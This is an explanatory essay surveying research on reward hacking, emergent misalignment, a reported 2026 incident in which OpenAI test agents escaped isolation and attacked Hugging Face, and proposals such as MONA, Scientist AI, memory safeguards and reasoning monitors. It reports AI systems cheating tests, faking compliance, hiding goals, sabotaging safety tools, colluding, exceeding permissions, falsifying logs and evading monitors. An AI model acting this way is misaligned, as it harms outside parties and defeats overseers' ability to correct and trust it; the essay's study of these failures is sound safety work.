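The exemption for imitators would also be hard to apply. In the 2024 interview, Cohen called language models an "unholy hybrid" whose strength came mostly from imitating text, with some fairly weak reinforcement learning added. Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning, and on longer tasks. No single increase turns an imitator into a long-term planning agent, so a regulator would have to decide where to draw the line.

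*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In the abstract of a talk, Cohen mentions several technical ways to remove an agent's incentive to take control, such as making it imitate people or care only about the near future. He says these methods seem to unavoidably make a system less capable, so a company or country that adopted them alone would be at a disadvantage. He therefore expects that governments will need to coordinate through international treaties with ways to verify compliance. In the meantime, he suggests export controls on the relevant hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests.

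## What goal-trained language models have done in practice

Cohen expects a sufficiently capable agent to interfere with how it receives its reward. Language models already do this on a small scale through reward hacking. For example, a coding model might end its program before any tests run so that none can fail. Researchers have studied whether models that learn such tricks also start to misbehave in other ways. In July 2026, cheating on a test led hundreds of OpenAI's agents to take part in an attack on another company's systems.

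### From cheating to wider misconduct

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment on this question in November 2025. They told a pretrained model about a few ways to cheat, either in its instructions or in made-up documents added to its training text. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where these tricks worked.

According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary bad actors and fake compliance with safety rules. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it should hide its aim of hacking Anthropic's servers, and falsely said it wanted to help people. When they asked for help with code for their safety study, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting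 misconduct. Anthropic had not trained it to do any of this.

When the instructions allowed cheating, the model still cheated but showed far less of the other misconduct, which increased when the instructions strictly forbade cheating. The tricks were the same in both cases, so the difference probably came from what the instructions implied about them. Human writing often links cheating with lying and sabotage. A model rewarded for breaking a rule may therefore start to act like someone who breaks rules, which is less likely if the trick was permitted. Researchers call permitting the cheating in this way "inoculation prompting".

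A Go program could not generalise in this way, because it has no concept of cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an older agent that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing a boat race. That agent knew nothing outside its game, so learning the trick could not make it dishonest about anything else.

### How well the result holds up

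Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar spread in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so a correct program would fail them. They then averaged ten measures of misconduct into one score. Two of the scenarios they used offer the model a way to keep or gain power. In one, the model learns that its company may soon install a system that could detect its misconduct, and it has information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. In the other, it works for an investment firm that will give it a larger role if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it could frame one.

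Models that learned to cheat had worse misconduct scores than models that did not. With inoculation prompting, the models still cheated, but their scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission in advance, by training it on about 56,000 made-up documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then praised reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. Yet after reinforcement learning, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the four highest scores would all fall in that group by chance only once in 126 times. The documents alone had already made the model behave worse in the monitoring test, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that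 test. The model's stated view of cheating was therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat would affect its behaviour, which is another reason not to rely on answers such as the one GPT-4o gave Thorstad.

Other researchers have found less misconduct. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models usually learned to cheat, but the wider effects varied from run to run. One of the worst models misbehaved 12.8 per cent of the time on average across six tests. It framed a colleague in 65 per cent of attempts on one test, but averaged only about 2.4 per cent on the other five. In a second run, the same model framed the colleague 39 per cent of the time. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit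 in this study.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found that cheating on programming tasks led to almost no other misconduct. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of these tasks without telling them how to cheat. Both models found ways to cheat on their own, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But their scores on Anthropic's six tests of misconduct stayed near zero, apart from some failures in the monitoring test that Kimi had also shown before training. Strict warnings against cheating, added partway through training, did not change this, although such warnings had made Anthropic's model behave worse.

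Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a collection of tricks instead of a general character. They also suspect that documents about reward hacking, which they did not use, may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait with a bad reputation. The choice of models is probably not the main explanation, since both became broadly misaligned when the team trained them to imitate examples of bad behaviour. One reader of their post claimed that several earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment had failed and were never published. If so, the published experiments make it look more common than it is.

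### Misconduct that appears only in some settings

Anthropic also tried to correct its model with further training on human preferences. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern after several common remedies. They trained models to imitate bad examples, which is simpler than reinforcement learning but can have similar effects.

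In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful answers. The model gave harmful or deceptive answers at most 2.1 per cent of the time in normal conversation, but 43.3 per cent of the time when instructed to format its answers like code. Training on good examples after the insecure code worked much better, and 10,000 of them reduced GPT-4o's rate to near zero in conversation and 0.41 per cent with the code format.

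Inoculation prompting also did not remove all misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction telling it to do so. It later behaved well without the instruction, but when they repeated the instruction word for word, it gave misaligned answers to 11.6 per cent of unrelated questions. The rate was 21.6 per cent when the training answers came from a different model instead of GPT-4.1 itself. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to Anthropic's method. A safety test that uses only ordinary conversation could miss all of these effects.

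### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Over several days, many of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

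*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

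Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

The agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Most had already cheated to get the secret code. They concluded from the published description of the test that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code, and they tried to find out more about it at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so days of persistent work did nothing for their scores.

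One agent coordinated much of the work and gave out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. Some agents tried to gain information for the rest by running experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own reward. OpenAI suggests that the unauthorised communication began because it had trained its models to work in teams on other tasks.

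CivBench's agents often dropped plans within ten turns, but the agents in this incident kept projects going for days. One likely reason is that their messages stored the plans outside any single agent, so a new agent could read what the others were doing and take over part of the work. SAGA's regular goals had a similar effect in Freeciv. Because these runs were evaluations rather than training, the agents' discoveries were saved in their messages and did not change the models' weights.

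### Whether the agents knew it was wrong

In an early Fortune report (2026), a Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Wijk and colleagues found, however, that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help each other. Of the 533 agents using the message system during the main part of the attack, more than 90 per cent took part.

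Some agents refused, and one of them wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm and paused, but went ahead after a fellow agent gave it permission and a six-minute deadline. The fellow agent had no authority to give permission. Pretraining had given these models the relevant moral ideas, as Thorstad would expect, but those ideas did not reliably determine what the agents did.

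At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small, successful tests of how to do it. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents always aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But people read the same records, so falsifying them on a larger scale would have made the incident harder to investigate.

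### OpenAI's explanation and the limits of the inquiry

OpenAI attributes the incident to four kinds of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

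Agents left their first unauthorised message in May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI discovered the July activity only on 19 July, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. This suggests customers faced much less risk than the incident alone would imply. It also means the models' good behaviour depended heavily on their surroundings, as in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

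OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run the research model. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents or exaggerated how well they coordinated.

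One reader of the forum version of the report criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation conducted under such restrictive terms, and wanted the investigators to have the kind of access that transport accident investigators get. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Cotra (2026) agrees in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and adds that it might be the last one people get.

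### When cheating makes skill hard to measure

A few weeks before the incident, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide whether to count such attempts as failures, as successes, or not at all.

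For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in three, failing honestly in one and cheating in six. If b is 1 in METR's curve, the time horizon is 16 hours times the ratio of successes to failures.

| Cheating counts as | Successes and failures in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 3 and 7 | 7 hours | 11.3 hours |
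| Nothing (left out) | 3 and 1 | 48 hours | 71 hours |
| Success | 9 and 1 | 144 hours | over 270 hours |

Counting cheating as failure ignores that the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with solving a task it didn't solve. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated makes it look too capable if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this would put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But the margin of error for that estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours, and the margin for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors.

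METR found the cheating partly reassuring because it was easy to see. If OpenAI can catch and report such cheating, it should also be able to catch more serious misconduct. METR would be more worried if a later model showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had already reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

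This reassurance depended partly on OpenAI's extensive monitoring of the models it used internally. But in July, the programs that monitor agents' written reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### How far ahead the agents' goals reach

Some of the agents' behaviour in July resembled instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some of them stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might help the group in many ways. But this behaviour grew out of an attempt to pass a test. The agents also readily took on new goals when others suggested them, though an agent with a stable long-term aim should have been harder to redirect.

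A model's reasons for seeking reward are difficult to infer from its behaviour alone. On its alignment blog, OpenAI defines reward-seeking as adjusting behaviour to what the model believes its grader rewards. A model might do this because it wants the grader's approval for its own sake, or to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. The definition covers both, but only the second requires the model to look beyond the current task.

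For Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. But the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. This suggests that a model can be willing to do serious harm without having any long-term aim.

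A goal that ends with the current task offers less protection as tasks get longer. The ten-step detour in the earlier example was worth taking only when the task was long enough. In the July incident, the agents' budgets let some of them run for many days, long enough for a large detour even though their goal was only to pass a test.

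## Proposals for making such agents safer

A safety test applies to the version of an agent that was tested. For a frozen model, test results are a reasonable basis for release because customers get the same weights that the developers tested. An agent that keeps learning differs from the tested version after every change to its weights, memory or tools. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies "loss of certification" as the main drawback of learning after release. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, outside sign-offs and reviews by people who tried to make it misbehave, all of which apply to one set of weights.

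*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that freezing an agent does not make it safer, because the world changes around it until it fails or someone has to step in. For example, a medical assistant that never learns about a newly discovered drug interaction will keep giving dangerous advice. The safety of an agent that keeps learning depends largely on how far its behaviour shifts, which several groups have now measured.

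### Changes to weights

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow). In one method, a language model invents coding problems and trains on its own solutions. Safety scores fell in every model they checked, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Another agent stopped avoiding phishing websites after training itself to operate a computer.

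In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) measured how often three small models refused harmful requests during self-training. At first the models refused 96 to 99 per cent of 520 requests. After 500 steps they refused about 70 to 75 per cent, and most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. SIMA 2 lost some of its mathematical ability in a similar way.

Liu and colleagues propose protecting the internal features that contribute most to refusals, which make up less than 2 per cent of the total. Training then maximises

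task reward − λ × change in the refusal features

where λ sets the strength of the protection. They report that this preserved refusals better than adding a reward for safe answers, with little loss of ability. But it protects only behaviour that researchers can locate beforehand. Refusing an openly harmful request is probably much easier to locate than judging whether an agent needs the computing power it asks for.

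### Changes to memory

An agent can become less safe even when its weights are frozen. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its context, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4 per cent to 54.4 per cent.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in seven models whose memories came only from harmless tasks. In a web browser, GPT-4o complied with 37 per cent of harmful requests without memories and 51 per cent with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17 to 22 per cent. When the team replaced the memories with equally long instructions, the rates were 38 and 17 per cent, so the content of the memories caused the increase. The memories mostly describe how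 to get things done and contain few examples of stopping. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse some harmless requests.

The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until after round 50, when it gave a customer an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to good ratings, and by round 60 its safety score had collapsed. The score came from only ten test questions, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) argues that such shifts tend to reinforce themselves, as feedback from the environment gradually outweighs the original training.

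### Changes to tools and workflow

A tool that an agent writes for one task can be unsafe when the agent reuses it for another. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool that finds names, phone numbers and similar details in customer data. The agent later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Across 25 test cases that paired a harmless task with a riskier one, eight then-leading models acted unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average.

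Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, traced how a harmful procedure survives in a library of saved skills. Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and tells it to save the script as the team's standard. Weeks later someone asks for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the one that leaks the files. In the experiment, agents did 18 practice tasks, half of them malicious, and then three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only the skill library. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of the combinations caused harm in the new session. When the practice tasks were all harmless, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent. Every agent ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the rates may differ for other models.

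Shao and colleagues also used a program called AFlow to rearrange an agent's workflow, using Monte Carlo tree search to find the version that scored best on programming tasks. The winning version looked harmless. It generated three answers and combined them into one, but the agent's refusal rate for harmful code fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and refusals contain little detail. If each attempt refuses independently 36.3 per cent of the time, and the combining step discards refusals whenever it has another answer, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do. That happens 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, of the time, which is close to the measured rate.

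The next table shows how often agents refused harmful requests before and after these changes, and how much a short written reminder about safety or independent judgement helped.

| What changed | Model | Before | After | After, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Three small models | 96–99% | 70–75% | – |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

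*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-changing personal assistants with frozen copies of the same assistants. Across all the attempts, the self-changing assistants failed the safety tests 32 per cent of the time and the frozen ones 24 per cent. This gap is probably too large, because the search for test tasks favoured those that only the self-changing assistant would fail. The team highlights runs that it selected because the self-changing assistants failed some tests (43.9 per cent) and the frozen ones failed none. In those runs, learning also raised the share of tasks completed from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent, so developers have a reason to accept some of the risk.

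### Testing again after each change

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) points out that repeating all the safety tests after every update is often too slow or expensive. It proposes calculating a region of weights within which a chosen safety property provably holds. Training could then change the weights freely within that region without a new test. The method is useful only if researchers can prove the property for a region large enough to allow learning.

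*RADE* (2026) suggests a simpler check:

drift = share of requests on which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

The possible outcomes include answering, refusing and asking a person. Drift can be an improvement, so the measure only identifies requests that someone should look at. It also misses rare changes. If a new version behaves differently on one request in 5,000, a test of 1,000 typical requests has only an 18 per cent chance of including at least one such request, while an agent that handles a million requests would meet about 200.

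*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends testing each proposed change in isolation on a fixed set of scenarios, releasing it gradually, and keeping an earlier version to return to. It notes that there is still little direct evidence on automatically recertifying continuously updated systems. A fixed set of scenarios also can't cover everything a learning agent might start to do. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that drift can go unnoticed even with a complete record of updates, because the agent's criterion for selecting updates may have changed.

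### MONA

Since tests will miss some harmful plans, another approach is to give agents less reason to form them. *MONA* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, however much later they come. Under MONA, each action is trained on

reward = immediate result + overseer's approval

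The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like, but later results don't change the reward for earlier actions.

One of the test environments is a small grid with boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns a reward for each box it pushes into the hole. The designers want only one box there, so the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera first, then put in others unseen. Suppose this trick earns 2 in total and the honest route earns 1, with the following approval for the opening move:

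| Opening move | Credit in ordinary training | Immediate result | Approval | Reward under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a box toward the hole | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Push a box toward the camera | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours blocking the camera. MONA favours the honest route even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, as long as they see no reason to approve of moving a box toward the camera. In the paper's experiments, MONA prevented tricks of this kind that ordinary training had produced. The protection disappears if overseers wait to see how attempts end before approving them, because a successful trick would then earn higher ratings.

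In the earlier example of the ten-step detour to acquire a resource, a MONA agent has a reason to start the detour only if the overseer's extra approval is worth more than the reward the agent gives up, however long the task is.

The drawback is that the agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. Such an overseer would probably have given little approval to Move 37, the apparent mistake by AlphaGo that Hassabis recalled, and the move's later value would not have counted. This is a considerable loss, because finding strategies that people have missed is one of the main reasons to add reinforcement learning to a language model. A better overseer, such as a person working with an AI adviser, would reduce it.

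People also can't rate every action in a task with thousands of steps, so a trained network would have to supply most of the approval. The agent could then learn actions that the network rates highly but that don't help with the task, as DeepSeek's model learned to exploit a learned scorer. *MONA* accepts that such single-step tricks remain possible but considers them easier to deal with than long plans. A language model may also know long plans from its pretraining text, and MONA removes a reason to develop such plans without removing that knowledge.

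### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes building a system with no goals, called Scientist AI. One part of the system develops theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientist AI could help with research, including on how to build more capable AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

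A system that only predicts could still acquire something like a goal. If training rewarded it for accurate forecasts of a share price, it might learn to publish forecasts that move the price in the predicted direction. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a training objective that doesn't depend on how the system's answers affect the world. They would also restrict the system to hypothetical questions, such as what the price would be if nobody saw the forecast.

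The most common objection is that a predictor becomes an agent as soon as someone puts it in a loop. MuZero's world model only predicts, but a short search program turns it into a strong planner. Similarly, a user could ask a Scientist AI to predict the results of a hundred actions, carry out the best one, report what happened and ask again. Carlsmith's definition of a planner would cover the whole arrangement, even though the predictor has no goal.

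One argument for the design is that the predictor in such a loop would have no incentive to distort its answers and people would still choose the goal, which is an advantage over an agent with hidden aims. But this doesn't help if people choose a harmful goal, or a badly specified one that a good predictor then helps them pursue very effectively. The design would therefore need controls on who can use the predictor and how.

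The guardrail also has a drawback that grows with the length of the task. If it allows any action with less than a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm, an agent that takes 10,000 actions just under this limit has a 63 per cent chance of causing such harm at least once. A much stricter limit would block more useful actions. The guardrail could assess whole plans instead, but it would have to predict much further ahead.

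The 2025 paper argues for the design but does not test a working system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, later that year to develop the design. Nobody appears to have built a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading language models yet.

### Keeping lessons in readable memory

Developers can also keep an agent's weights frozen and store what it learns as text or code, as with SAGA in Freeciv. People or programs can then inspect each change and remove it, although the experiments on memory and skills show that learning this way can still be unsafe.

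In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can repair their own memories. They added misleading entries to the memories, such as stories about coffee curing headaches that left out the medical cautions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 67 per cent of first-round questions. When it could search the web and correct its memory, the rate fell to 19 per cent. Simulated users then praised risky answers and criticised cautious ones, and by the third round the rate had risen to 30 per cent. Correcting memories helped less in tasks involving tools, where the first-round rate fell only from 75 to 54 per cent.

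Mao and colleagues built a safeguard called SafeEvolve, in which one model reads each new skill and another deletes or narrows any unsafe steps. The system also retires skills that later lead to harm. The table gives results for the new session, averaged over two learning methods. "Usefulness only" runs the same process but judges skills only by whether they help with tasks. SecureClaw is an existing set of security rules.

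| Safeguard | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks that caused harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve was by far the best at keeping unsafe skills out of use, but its repairs sometimes removed steps the agent needed, so the agent completed fewer tasks. SafeEvolve-UP, which tests a repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it, avoided most of this loss. Reducing harm is a weak reason to choose SafeEvolve over SecureClaw, because SafeEvolve led by only one task in 150 on that measure and the agent completed far more tasks with SecureClaw.

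Readable files also help only if the reader notices the problem. When a language model rated how legitimate the unsafe steps in saved skills would look to a reviewer, the average was about 4 out of 5 for several learning methods. In one of Das and colleagues' tests, an agent changed a tool that hid private details by default so that it hid them only on request. A busy reviewer could easily miss such a change. The Gemini agents that beat Minecraft wrote far more programs than most people could check properly in the time available.

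Freezing an agent's weights also limits what it can learn. Written warnings barely improved language models' judgement of Freeciv positions, while training a small model on replayed games improved it greatly. A developer who lets an agent learn only through readable memory must give up most of the learning that comes from training, or save it for occasional retraining followed by a full round of tests.

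### Whether written reasoning stays informative

An agent's reasoning before it acts can reveal problems that its memory files don't. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read the reasoning of assistants running on Kimi K2.5. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of the harmful outputs caused by a change to the assistant's memory or standing instructions, but only 55 per cent of those caused by a tool or skill, because the reasoning could look harmless when the fault was inside the tool.

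Such a monitor works only while models keep writing down what matters. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what its reasoning shows. According to Forkast, its score for this kind of control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes hid sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors.

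OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. But the model's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports a decline on the company's standard monitorability tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that the decline appears at most output lengths.

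The decline also makes some good news harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better alignment, and other tests of Astra support that view. But fewer flags could also mean that the model's reasoning reveals less, a concern METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

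It isn't clear how much of the decline comes from training, because Astra also has a different architecture. It is a looped transformer, which passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can do more of its work without showing it in the text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check alignment that don't rely on written reasoning.

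### Safety frameworks and models that change

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that continual learning could undermine rules that apply to one model at a time. A model that was safe at release could become unsafe if malicious users feed it bad data or if it accidentally unlearns its safety training. The paper suggests monitoring models after release, though it says much will depend on how continual learning works in practice.

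OpenAI's measures for Astra include some of both approaches. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI assigned the model a risk level before release. It also checked that Astra resists the methods people had used to get around earlier models' rules, and it now requires an alignment evaluation before its staff can use such a model. These checks apply to a particular version, but OpenAI also monitors every outside use of Astra that involves tools, which could catch misbehaviour an agent learned after release. Its safety overview doesn't mention any new test for a customer's agent that has built up its own memories or skills, although the experiments on frozen models show that these alone can change behaviour considerably.

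Robotics researchers have proposed more specific rules. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists changes that should lead developers to review their safety claims, including learning during use, new tools, new tasks and new users. After a minor change, developers would run only the tests it affects, while a change to the robot's core behaviour or physical powers might require a full evaluation. For a software agent, a new skill that reads private files could trigger tests of that skill and the tasks likely to use it before the agent can save it.
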